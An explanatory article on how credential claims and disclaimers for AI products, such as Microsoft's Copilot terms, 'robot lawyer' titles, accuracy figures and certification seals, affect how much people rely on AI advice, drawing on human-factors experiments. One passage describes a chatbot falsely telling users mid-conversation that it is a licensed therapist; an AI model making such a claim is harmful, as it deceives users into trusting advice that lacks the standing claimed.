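# How claims about a product's credentials shape how much users rely on AI advice

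## What is a credential claim, and what does it mean to rely on AI advice?

A credential claim is any statement or cue that a product has a competence, rank, test result, approval or licence that would justify following its advice. A disclaimer is a provider's statement that the product may be wrong or that people should not rely on it. Companies that sell AI systems usually make both. Psychologists, human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) and consumer-protection lawyers have all asked how such statements affect people, including those who never notice them. Microsoft sold Copilot, its AI assistant for answering questions and drafting documents, with both, and the mismatch between them made the news in April 2026.

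### The Copilot terms

Microsoft (2025) wrote that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" in the terms of use for the consumer version, which took effect on 24 October 2025. It also warned that Copilot can make mistakes, that users should not rely on it for important advice and that they used it at their own risk. The disclaimer was seventh in a list of warnings, after notices that Copilot may include advertising and that Microsoft may limit its speed. Earlier in the same document, Microsoft told users to check what Copilot gives them before they make decisions or act. That advice makes sense only if people will act on some of the answers, which contradicts the claim that Copilot is only for entertainment.

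Users began sharing the clause online in early April 2026. It looked absurd because Microsoft had advertised Copilot for years as a tool for getting work done, a contrast reflected in the title of Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot "Entertainment Only" While Selling It as a Productivity Tool*. Microsoft did not defend the wording. It told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot is meant for all use cases. It told PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from when Copilot was a chatbot in the Bing search engine, and promised to change it in the next update, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only"*. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*, whose title comes from Microsoft's reply, dates the wording to 2023 and compares the clause with warnings in OpenAI's and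 Anthropic's terms. Windows Latest thought such caution normal for an AI company but found the word "entertainment" very odd even in a legal document.

Microsoft's "legacy" explanation is partly right. The earliest version of its *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, from when people had to join a waiting list for the chatbot, already has the phrase "for entertainment purposes" and an instruction not to use the service for "advice of any kind". But in October 2025 the company announced that it had rewritten the terms to make them clearer and simpler. That rewrite, made less than six months before Microsoft described the clause as a leftover, added the word "only" and narrowed "advice of any kind" to "important advice".

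Some of the confusion arose because Microsoft sells several products called Copilot. Office Watch explained that individuals and businesses have different terms and that the entertainment clause did not apply to everyone. The October 2025 terms don't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into the company's office software, unless stated otherwise in a particular app. In its terms for business customers, Microsoft warns against any use in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, and says its online services cannot replace professional medical advice. It also promises, on certain conditions, to defend customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the AI's output, which suggests that it expects them to use that output for more than entertainment.

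The conflict remains even when consumer and business products are considered separately. One of the earlier versions of the consumer terms expressly covered Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com. Under those terms, a subscriber who paid for Copilot's help with a report at home was not supposed to use it for advice at all.

Microsoft seems to have been slow to make the promised change. In mid-May 2026, its page of superseded terms did not yet list the October 2025 version, which suggests that the clause was still in force a month after the complaints. Microsoft (2026) then revised its Services Agreement, the general contract for its consumer products, effective 30 September 2026. According to Microsoft's summary, the revision renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms, recorded a passage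 in that agreement that bars users from letting the AI services make decisions with a consequential effect on a person's finances, legal position or employment without appropriate human oversight. Neither document shows whether Microsoft has deleted the entertainment phrase from the separate Copilot terms.

In its *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)*, dated 18 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) now presents the consumer product as a way to move "from idea to finished work", and lists research, shopping, study and sending email among its intended uses. In November 2026, Microsoft described it on the product's home page as "AI built to help you get things done".

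### Kinds of credential claim

Slogans like these are mild credential claims. Microsoft tells people what Copilot is for and leaves them to infer that it does the job well. Other companies make much stronger claims, which vary in the reason they give users to follow the AI's advice.

Describing a product with a human title or role implies that it has the standing of that occupation. DoNotPay, a US subscription service, advertised itself as a "robot lawyer" until the Federal Trade Commission brought a deception case against it. "AI doctor" and "expert system" are similar claims. A title has no measurable content, which is part of its appeal to advertisers. People who hear "lawyer" think of training, a duty to the client and someone to complain to, but the product may come with none of these.

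A stated accuracy is the success rate that users are told a system has, whether or not it is true. A figure such as "98% accurate" is harder to check than it looks, because it depends on which questions the developer tested the system on and what counted as a right answer. A rate that is true for common skin conditions photographed in a clinic is a poor guide to how well the system will identify a rare condition photographed at home.

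Companies also advertise exam results, such as a pass on a bar exam or a medical licensing exam, and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems. A person who passes a professional exam can usually also interview a client or notice that a form is missing a page. A pass is weaker evidence of such abilities in an AI system, because the developer may have trained it on questions very like the ones in the exam. A system can also score well on hard written questions while failing at something every successful human candidate finds easy.

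A seal or other institutional backing substitutes a third party's judgement for the user's own. Certification marks and phrases like "developed with physicians" are obvious examples, but a name or logo alone can have the same effect, such as a hospital's name above the chatbot on its website or Microsoft's on the Copilot button in Word. The value of this backing depends on what the third party examined, which users can rarely find out.

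A chatbot may also claim a licence for itself, describing itself mid-conversation as a licensed therapist and perhaps giving a licence number. Professional boards license people, so this claim is false in practice, whereas a title is merely vague and an accuracy figure may be true. Unlike those claims, it may be one that the company's staff never wrote or saw, and the user reads it while deciding whether to take the advice.

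### Where disclaimers appear

Disclaimers differ more in placement than in wording, and placement determines who sees them and when. Few people read terms of use, so users see the disclaimers there when they open an account, if at all. Companies write these disclaimers at least partly for courts. In the Copilot terms, the entertainment clause appears directly above a statement that Microsoft gives no warranty and a clause in which users agree to cover Microsoft's losses from claims over their use of the product. A disclaimer can serve that legal purpose even if no user sees it, so its presence doesn't show that anyone expected it to change behaviour.

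A second place is the interface itself, typically a short fixed line near the box where the user types. In the August 2026 note, Microsoft reports that it uses such a line to remind Copilot users that the assistant can make mistakes. It says its disclosures are meant to "minimize the risk of overreliance", an effect that can be tested. But the same line appears under a correct battle date and an invented court case, so it doesn't help users tell them apart unless it prompts them to check.

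Developers can also have the system put a warning inside the answer, for example that the right dose depends on the patient's kidney function and a pharmacist should confirm it. The warning can vary with the question, so that it appears in answers about prescriptions but not in recipes. Whether it tracks the risk of error depends on how well the system detects when it is likely to be wrong.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

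*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See that most later work in the field builds on, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, in which the user acts on the system's advice or changes an answer towards it. People often treat the two as the same thing, and survey questions such as "How much do you trust this assistant?" encourage this.

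Trust affects how much people rely on AI advice but does not determine it. An employee with forty emails to answer may send an assistant's drafts despite thinking poorly of them, because the alternative is to stay until nine. An accountant may think highly of the same assistant and still do the sums herself, because she trusts herself more. Lee and See took both workload and self-confidence into account. A warning can therefore lower the trust people report in a questionnaire without changing their behavior, and an experiment that measured only reported trust would count that warning as a success.

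Trust is calibrated when it matches how good the system is, so high trust is not a fault in itself. If a system is right 80% of the time, a user who expects 95% trusts it too much, and one who expects 50% trusts it too little. Lee and See added a second property, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. A user who expects 80% accuracy on every topic from an assistant that is right 99% of the time about grammar and 61% of the time about tax may be well calibrated on average but has no resolution. Credential claims tend not to distinguish between tasks; "robot lawyer", for example, raises expectations for every legal question.

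Lee and See also sorted the information on which people base their trust: how well the system performs, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. The Copilot episode was a conflict over purpose, because Microsoft described products with the same name as being for "entertainment purposes only" and for "finished work". Microsoft also gives consumers little information for judging how well Copilot performs. In its August 2026 note, the company explains that performance cannot simply mean accuracy, since two people may find the same output differently useful, and that it broadly takes performance to mean that the application performs as users expect. This definition is defensible when the task is writing a poem, but it is circular for questions with right answers, because it gives users no independent basis for deciding what to expect.

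The usual terms for failures of calibration come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when a crew stops watching an instrument because the autopilot has always been right. The term doesn't imply bad intent here, although in AI policy it commonly refers to crimes committed with AI. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Their standard example is an alarm that operators switch off because it has gone off falsely so often. Credential claims carry an obvious risk of misuse. Disclaimers are supposed to reduce that risk, but a disclaimer that lowered reliance too far would cause disuse.

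### Measuring reliance

When the advice is a number, researchers mostly measure reliance with the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far the participant moved toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice.

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

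Suppose a participant first guesses that a jar holds 100 beans. The AI system's advice is 200, and she settles on 160. Her weight is (160 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.6. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it outright. A participant who overshoots to 220 scores 1.2. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to drop the trial. A mean of 0.5 is ambiguous, because it can come from a group in which everyone moved halfway or from one in which half the people copied the advice and the other half ignored it.

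The measure also does not reflect whether the advice was good. If the jar held 190 beans, the participant cut her error from 90 to 30 by moving to 160, but if it held 105, the same move raised her error from 5 to 55. The weight is 0.6 in both cases. An experiment in which the label "expert" raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore shows that reliance increased, but not whether decisions got better or worse.

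To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, a researcher must know which pieces of advice were wrong. In an invented example, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, so its rate is the share of the 20 wrong answers that the user followed. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, so its rate is the share of the 80 right answers that the user rejected. The table shows one user without a warning and two possible results of adding a warning.

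| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | User's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 16 | 88 | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 76 |
| Warning, general doubt | 64 | 14 | 78 | 16 ÷ 80 = 20% | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 70 |
| Warning, selective doubt | 72 | 6 | 78 | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% | 86 |

Either warning lowers total reliance from 88 to 78. With selective doubt, the user rejects ten more wrong answers and no more right ones, so her score rises from 76 correct answers to 86, which is better than the AI system alone. With general doubt, she rejects two more wrong answers and eight more right ones, so her score falls from 76 to 70. If a study reported only how often people followed the advice, the two warnings would appear to have the same effect.

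Even the over-reliance rate is misleading on its own. It improves under general doubt too, from 80% to 70%, while the user's answers get worse. A better sign of judgement is the gap between how often she follows right advice and how often she follows wrong advice. Without a warning, she follows 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a gap of 10 points. Under general doubt, she follows 80% and 70%. The gap is still 10 points because she has become more reluctant to follow advice but no better at spotting errors. Under selective doubt, the gap widens to 60 points. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it requires a large gap.

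Published reliance rates may not be comparable because studies calculate them differently. Some researchers divide by the total number of questions, which would turn the 80% in the first row into 16%. Others count every match between the user's answer and the advice as reliance, even if the user would have given the same answer without the advice. Researchers can avoid this second problem by asking users for an answer before showing them the advice, but few people work this way when they consult a chatbot.

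General doubt is still sometimes worthwhile. In the table, it prevents two errors of over-reliance but causes eight of under-reliance, so it helps the user only if acting on wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is quite plausible for a drug dose, since a wrong answer can injure someone and an unnecessary doubt may lead only to a call to a pharmacist. It is probably not true of a spreadsheet formula.

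## Does calling an AI an expert make people follow its advice?

Calling an automated aid an expert makes people follow it somewhat more, at least until they see it fail. The effect is modest and clearer in people's stated intentions than in their behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that human-factors researchers ran in the 2000s, long before chatbots. They gave everyone the same aid and changed only how they described its standing, which they called its "pedigree", so any difference in behaviour had to come from the description.

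### One aid, two descriptions

Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, had people screen simulated airline luggage with the help of an adviser. The adviser was presented as either a machine or a person, and as either an expert or a novice. Participants depended more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" person. But when the "expert" machine made mistakes, they followed it significantly less than they followed an "expert" person, even though they reported higher trust in machines than in people throughout.

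Spain's 2009 doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, describes a 2007 luggage-screening study by Madhavan and Wiegmann. Participants screened 200 bags with an adviser that was right either 70% or 90% of the time. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, they at first followed the "expert" machine more than the "novice" one, but by the end they followed it less. They also came to think the "novice" was more reliable, although both made the same share of errors. When the adviser was right 90% of the time, they thought the "expert" was more reliable.

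Spain also describes a 2008 experiment by Mayer with a simulated warehouse system. People who had read that the system performed well depended on it more than people who had read that it performed badly, but only in the first session.

In Spain's own experiment, students saw a simulated radar image for one second and then had to say whether it contained an enemy target. He recruited 115 students and analysed the data of 106, of whom 80 had an automated aid and the rest worked alone. The aided students all used the same software, but they read different descriptions of it. Half read about "Contrast Detector", described as a small technical college's product with "relatively ineffective" algorithms that had fallen short of the standard for such systems. The other half read about "Super Contrast Detector", described as a product of the country's top military research firm that US forces were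 already using in the Middle East. Both groups had to answer questions about their description correctly before they could begin.

For every image, the aid reported that a target could be present and gave its confidence as 25%, 50% or 75%. Targets appeared in exactly that share of the images at each confidence level. Students with the "expert" aid reported a target on 58% of the images, compared with 52% for students with the "novice" aid. On images without a target, the rates were 51% and 45%.

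Both gaps are six points, which suggests that the title made students more willing to say yes but no better at judging when they should. General doubt has the opposite effect. Spain found no significant difference between the two groups' overall scores, but his scoring deducted one point for a false alarm, the same as for a missed target. The extra false alarms would matter for soldiers, because firing on a friendly vehicle is a more serious mistake.

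Spain also argued that students "over-complied" with the expert aid, since they said yes to 82% of the poor-quality images on which it was 75% confident. I would not put much weight on that, because a student who could make out nothing in those images would have scored best by always saying yes. Students made a clearer mistake when the aid was 25% confident, saying yes too often under both descriptions.

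A bigger problem with attributing the six points to the word "expert" is that Spain compared praise with disparagement. No group saw a neutral description of the aid, so some or all of the gap may come from students avoiding a product that had failed its tests. Companies choose between making a claim and making none, and the gap between those two is probably smaller.

### When the label matters most

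*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* reports a smaller study that Spain and his supervisor, James Bliss, ran on 41 students with much the same materials. Describing the aid as an "expert" or a "novice" made no significant difference when the images were fairly clear, but it did when they were poor and the aid was at least moderately confident. When the aid was 75% confident, students reported a target on about 85% of the poor images with the "expert" aid and 74% with the "novice" one. At 50% confidence, the figures were 66% and 53%. At 25%, the description again made no significant difference.

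This makes sense if people use a title as a substitute for evidence they can't get themselves. Lee and See's account of trust allows for this, because a person can either build trust by watching how a system performs, which takes time and effort, or put the system in a category and trust it as much as other members of that category. Users who can check the image themselves have less need to rely on the system's category.

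The same reasoning applies to a client who can't judge a legal argument. A 1999 experiment by Dijkstra, summarised by Spain, comes close to that situation. Participants decided three law cases with advice from an "expert" computer system and notes from an attorney. The system was always wrong and the attorney always right, yet participants followed the system too often, and those who did so reported less mental effort. However, Dijkstra didn't give any participants the same advice under a less impressive label, so they may have followed the system because it was a computer or because its arguments were good, rather than because it was called an expert.

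The effect of calling an AI an expert also depends on whether another adviser is present. In *Who's the real expert here?*, Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019) gave participants a human and an automated adviser at the same time and asked them to choose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs. Participants leaned towards the human unless the machine was described as having far greater expertise, in which case they leaned towards the machine. Madhavan's finding that people depended more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" person looks like the opposite, but her participants did not have to choose between two advisers who were both present. Her set-up is closer to asking a chatbot about a rash at midnight, while Pearson's is closer to bringing the chatbot's answer to a doctor.

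### The expectation that machines are near perfect

People punish an "expert" machine for errors that they forgive in an "expert" person. The usual explanation is that people expect machines, but not human experts, to work without mistakes, a belief that Dzindolet and colleagues called the perfect automation schema in 2002. Because a machine's error contradicts this expectation, people notice and remember it, and they end up thinking that the machine is worse than it is.

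Calling the machine an expert should strengthen the expectation. If so, users should rely on it heavily at first, when they have only the description to go on, and then sharply less after the first few errors.

Rational updating can explain part of that fall. Suppose a user thinks an "expert" aid has a 90% chance of being excellent (right 99% of the time) and a 10% chance of being poor (right 60% of the time). She expects it to be right about 95% of the time. If it then makes a mistake, the chance that it is excellent drops from 90% to 18% by Bayes' rule, because a poor aid errs 40 times as often as an excellent one: (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18. She now expects it to be right only 67% of the time. If she had started with a "novice" aid that she thought equally likely to be right 80% or 60% of the time, the same mistake would have lowered her expectation from 70% to 67%.

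One error is enough to make people rely on the two aids equally, and a sensible user would react this way. But sensible updating doesn't explain why, by the end of the luggage experiment, people followed the "expert" less than an equally accurate "novice". After 200 bags, both groups should have had roughly the same view of the same aid. For reliance on the expert to fall below reliance on the novice and stay there, people must hold an error against an expert more than the evidence warrants. This is the part of the theory that matters for companies, because if it is right, an inflated title eventually makes people rely on a mediocre product less than they should.

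Spain expected the steep fall in his radar task but did not find it. Students followed the aid less as the experiment went on, but he found no sign in his planned tests that reliance on the "expert" aid fell faster, and students still followed it more on average. He suggested that his aid's stated confidence protected it from the steep fall. The luggage and warehouse aids gave a flat yes or no, so each answer was clearly right or wrong, whereas an aid that says it is 50% confident has not clearly failed when no target turns up.

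Spain's questionnaire results seem to fit the theory better. Before the task, students rated their trust in the "expert" aid at an average of 4.82 on a seven-point scale and in the "novice" aid at 3.64. After they used the aids, the averages were 3.31 and 2.84. Trust fell by about 1.5 points for the "expert" aid and 0.8 for the "novice" aid, and the gap between them shrank by more than half. However, Spain did not test the difference between these drops and may have scored the before and after questionnaires differently. The "novice" aid also started with a lower rating, so its rating had less room to drop.

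The first half of the prediction has better support than the second. People start out trusting a machine more when it is called an expert. Whether they later turn against it seems to depend on how bad its advice is and how obvious its failures are.

### Certification seals

A seal is a credential from someone other than the seller. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested a seal for AI systems in three experiments. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Half of them saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. On seven-point scales, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and the intention to use such systems by 1.10 points.

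The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. Both labels had very large effects. The simple one raised intention to use by 2.2 points and the detailed one by about 2.5. The detailed label also produced more trust than the simple one, contrary to earlier advice to keep such labels short.

The researchers recruited both of those samples through social media and direct messages. For the third experiment, they recruited 846 people who roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and the effect was much smaller. Average intention to use was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it. That is still a real difference, and I think it is a better guide to how a seal might affect the public than the two-point difference in the second experiment. The label worked about as well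 for a music recommender as for a hiring system, although participants saw much more at stake in the hiring decision.

The third experiment also tested how a certification label affects competing products. Each participant rated two systems. People who saw a label on one system rated the competence of the other, unlabelled system at 3.92 on average, against 4.21 among people who saw no labels. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 against 3.32. A company could therefore lose customers because a rival's product has a label, even if its own product is just as good. But the researchers told participants that the second system "has not received a certification label". Companies rarely announce that their products lack one, and people may not notice that it's missing.

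A seal that certified MyJob's general trustworthiness, not its skill at choosing employees, led participants to rate it as more competent. They never saw MyJob assess an application, so they had nothing else to judge its competence by. De Almeida and colleagues measured trust and intention to use but gave participants no advice to follow, so their results provide little evidence about whether someone who sees the seal would act on a wrong answer.

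### Labels on text that people can read

Labels seem to matter less once people have an argument to read. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told one group that the author was "an expert AI model", told another that it was a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

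The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, but the labels made no significant difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, which rules out a large effect in either direction but not a small one. People did notice the label, since 94.6% of those in the AI group believed it. The labels also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Among older participants, however, the message raised support less with the AI label than with the human one.

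The experiment tested whether it matters that people know a text comes from AI, so it is less informative about the word "expert". No group was told that the author was an ordinary AI model. The label "AI" may have put readers off while "expert" reassured them, so that the two effects cancelled out. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm views, and they told GPT-4o to use evidence and cite experts, so the messages appealed to authority whatever their label. Changing one's opinion of college sports after reading an argument also differs from taking a pill because a chatbot recommended it.

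In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the source label separately from the writing style. For each of eight money problems, they wrote three versions of the same advice, with the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. One version was neutral and analytical like an AI assistant, one was structured like advice from a certified financial planner, and one was chatty like a post on an online forum. The 285 participants saw the advice labelled with the correct source, the wrong source or no source.

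Participants rated the planner's style higher than the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The differences were small to moderate, between 0.20 and 0.47 standard deviations. Participants still preferred the planner's style on eight measures when the advice had no label naming its supposed author. Adding the correct label changed little. Based on these results, a chatbot may gain more from writing like a financial planner than from claiming to be one.

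False labels did have some effect. Participants rated AI-style advice higher for overall quality and for how well it fitted the person's situation when a label attributed it to a human source. With an "expert" label, both ratings were 0.47 standard deviations higher than with no label. The researchers suspect that people read advice more critically when they think it comes from AI and defer more when they think it comes from an expert. If they are right, this is a serious problem, because a false title would weaken the scrutiny that might expose it. But they treat this part of the analysis as descriptive, and the participants were rating advice to fictional people, with no money of their own involved.

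### Presenting the system as a machine

Companies can also shape expectations without mentioning any qualification, by describing a chatbot as a companion or a tool. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos of under five minutes about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One presented them as machines, one as tools and one as companions. In the first of two experiments, people who watched the companion video credited the models with more mental abilities, such as having intentions, than people who watched another video or none.

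The second experiment tested reliance. Some of the 604 participants first watched a video. All of them then answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a response to each question from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong and, independently, made half of its explanations contradict themselves, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

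People chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had seen made no significant difference. The averages for the four groups were between 74% and 77%. But the videos did change how people handled the contradictions. Overall, participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones, while those who had seen the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%.

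With two options, someone who ignored Theta and guessed would agree with it half the time, so 57% agreement means these people had nearly stopped using the contradictory responses. That seems a reasonable way to treat a self-contradictory explanation, but it did not necessarily make them more accurate, because half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer. None of the groups could reliably tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones, and if anything people agreed with it more when it was wrong (80% against 71%). The machine video seems to have made people more alert to visible flaws in a response, but it did not give them the knowledge they needed to catch mistakes in fluent ones.

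### Descriptions when money is at stake

*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest recent test of whether a description changes reliance. Students in Osaka predicted a stock's price 30 days ahead from a graph of the previous year's prices. They earned more for better forecasts and could spend some of their points on advice before making a final forecast. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far students moved from their first forecast toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the two.

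In the first experiment, 311 students were each offered advice for sale from one source, which was an algorithm, certified financial analysts or other students. Those offered the algorithm's advice were willing to pay the most, 4.97 points on average, compared with 4.21 for the analysts' and 3.02 for other students'. Those who received a forecast moved about 80% of the way towards it if it came from the algorithm or the analysts, and 57% if it came from other students. The algorithm's forecasts were the worst of the three. Students who bought them hardly improved their accuracy, and after paying for the advice they were about three points worse off per question.

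The researchers wondered whether their instructions had oversold the advice. The instructions said that the algorithm had learned from twenty years of prices at 83 leading companies, and described the analysts' training and exams in detail. In a second experiment with 201 students, half read these descriptions and half saw only the words "algorithm" or "human expert". The descriptions changed neither what students would pay nor how much they used the advice. The average weight given to the algorithm's advice was 0.59 with the description and 0.62 without it. For the analysts' advice, it was 0.77 with the description and 0.71 without it.

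This is good evidence that extra credentials have little effect once people know what kind of adviser they have. It is weaker evidence about titles, because "human expert" is already a credential and the algorithm was never described as accurate. The weights also come only from students who had bought the advice and so presumably valued it.

By contrast, in Madhavan's older luggage-screening study, *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, people who read about what an aid did trusted it more and used it better than people who knew only that they would have an automated system. This was despite also reading that the aid was new and that its credibility "had yet to be established". Plainly describing what a system does may therefore help where boasting about it would not. It may also matter that the device was unfamiliar to the luggage screeners, while participants in Osaka already had some idea of what an algorithm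 or a financial analyst is.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement goes away when one looks at what each study measured and what it compared the claim with.

| Study | Did it measure reliance? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Madhavan (luggage, 2005) | Yes | "Expert" and "novice" advisers, human and machine |
| Spain | Yes | A praised aid and a disparaged one |
| Spain and Bliss | Yes | A praised aid and a disparaged one |
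| Pearson and colleagues | Yes | A machine and a human, with varying expertise |
| Hanaki and colleagues | Yes | A full description and a bare name |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, as agreement with answers | Three videos and no video |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No, change of opinion | "Expert AI model", human expert and no label |
| De Almeida and colleagues | No, trust and intention to use | A seal and no seal |
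| Kapadia and colleagues | No, ratings and intention to rely | Correct, missing and false labels |

The seals had the largest effects in the table, but these were effects on intentions, and participants risk nothing by saying they would use a certified system. Where researchers measured both attitudes and behaviour, the two sometimes didn't match. Chen's videos changed what people believed about language models but not how often they agreed with one overall. In Madhavan's luggage study, people kept reporting more trust in machines even as they followed the "expert" machine less. Pearson and colleagues did find that trust strongly predicted reliance, so attitudes are some evidence of behaviour. But we can't tell from a one-point rise in intention how many wrong answers people would follow.

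The comparison also matters, as the studies of behaviour that found the clearest effects of pedigree compared an "expert" with something described as inferior. When Hanaki and colleagues compared a fuller description with a bare name, they found no effect on reliance. A company deciding whether to put "expert" on its website is closer to the second case, so I expect the word to increase reliance less than Spain's six points suggest. The exception would be a product whose answers customers can't judge, since the description had its largest effect when the radar images were poor.

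The fall in reliance on "expert" machines depends on people seeing the machines fail. Spain's students learned after every image whether they had been right, and Hanaki's students in the second experiment saw the real price after every forecast. People who use a chatbot for legal or medical questions usually get no such feedback. A letter it drafted may fail months later, and they may never learn that the letter was the problem. Without visible failures, the early boost from a title could last much longer than in the laboratory, although none of these experiments followed people long enough to show that.

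Researchers could test the label "expert" directly by giving people the same chatbot with and without it, including some wrong answers, and counting how many of the right and wrong answers people acted on. This would not be hard to do, but none of the studies in the table used quite this design.

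## How do accuracy figures and exam scores change reliance?

Telling people that an AI system is highly accurate makes them follow its advice somewhat more, especially before they see how well it does. A middling figure makes little difference. A user who reads "98% accurate" usually can't tell from the number alone how likely the system is to be right about her own question, even though a number looks more informative than the word "expert" because someone could check it.

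### What "98% accurate" leaves out

The Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over accuracy figures that it said companies could not support, but a true figure can also mislead. Suppose 2% of the moles that people photograph and check with an app are cancerous. An app that labeled every mole harmless would be 98% accurate but miss every cancer. An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer or of the user working without help.

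An overall accuracy figure also combines different kinds of error. Two apps could each be wrong about two moles in every hundred, one by sending two healthy people to a doctor and the other by reassuring two people with cancer.

The choice of test questions matters a lot for products that cover many subjects. In an invented example, a company tests its legal chatbot on 1,000 questions.

| | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
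|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday matters | 960 | 956 | 99.6% |
| Deadlines for appeals | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |

The company can truthfully advertise 98%. A tenant who asks how long he has to appeal against an eviction will think the chance of a wrong answer is one in fifty, when it is really two in five. The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. If half of the customers' questions were about deadlines, the chatbot would be right only about 80% of the time. A shift like this could easily happen, because people have less need to ask about things they already know.

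Real products show smaller gaps of the same kind. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

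### Stated accuracy and experience

The best-known experiments on stated accuracy are by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In the first, 1,994 people in the US predicted whether one participant in each of 40 real speed dates would want to meet their date again. For each date, they read about the two daters, guessed, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some people read that the model's accuracy on a large group of speed daters was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, while others got no figure. After 20 dates, people saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

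Before they saw that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. The stated figure accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. After the screen gave them better evidence, it accounted for 1.4%. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no difference, though such a small reward is a poor test of how people make medical or legal decisions.

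All the stated figures were true. The researchers built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a separate set of 500 speed daters, then chose 40 dates for which all four made the same predictions. The models were right on 80% of those 40 dates, so the 95% figure was a poor guide to the predictions participants saw.

In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right about either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. At first, a stated accuracy of 90% made people follow either model more than a stated accuracy of 60% did. Once people had seen the results, the stated accuracy still had a significant effect on those with the 100% model, but not on those with the 55% model.

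An inflated claim can still affect reliance after people have seen how a model performs. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and the higher figure increased reliance even after people had seen the model score 55%. Participants saw the model's exact score beside their own, information that most users of AI products don't have. Changes in individuals' behaviour suggested that people compared the two scores and trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

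### Why middling figures do little

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested a less impressive accuracy figure. They asked 281 people to decide on ten loan applications with advice from an AI system that was right about seven of them. One group got no accuracy figure, and another read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the 75% figure and a comparison with something familiar, such as the punctuality of trains or the reliability of weather forecasts.

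Neither the accuracy figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how much people relied on the system. People who saw no figure got 54% of the decisions right, those who saw the figure got 55%, and those who also read a comparison got 48%. Some of the people in this last group had never taken the French trains used in the comparison, and one thought that weather forecasts were wrong most of the time. The results were no better in a second experiment with 248 people, each of whom saw several comparisons.

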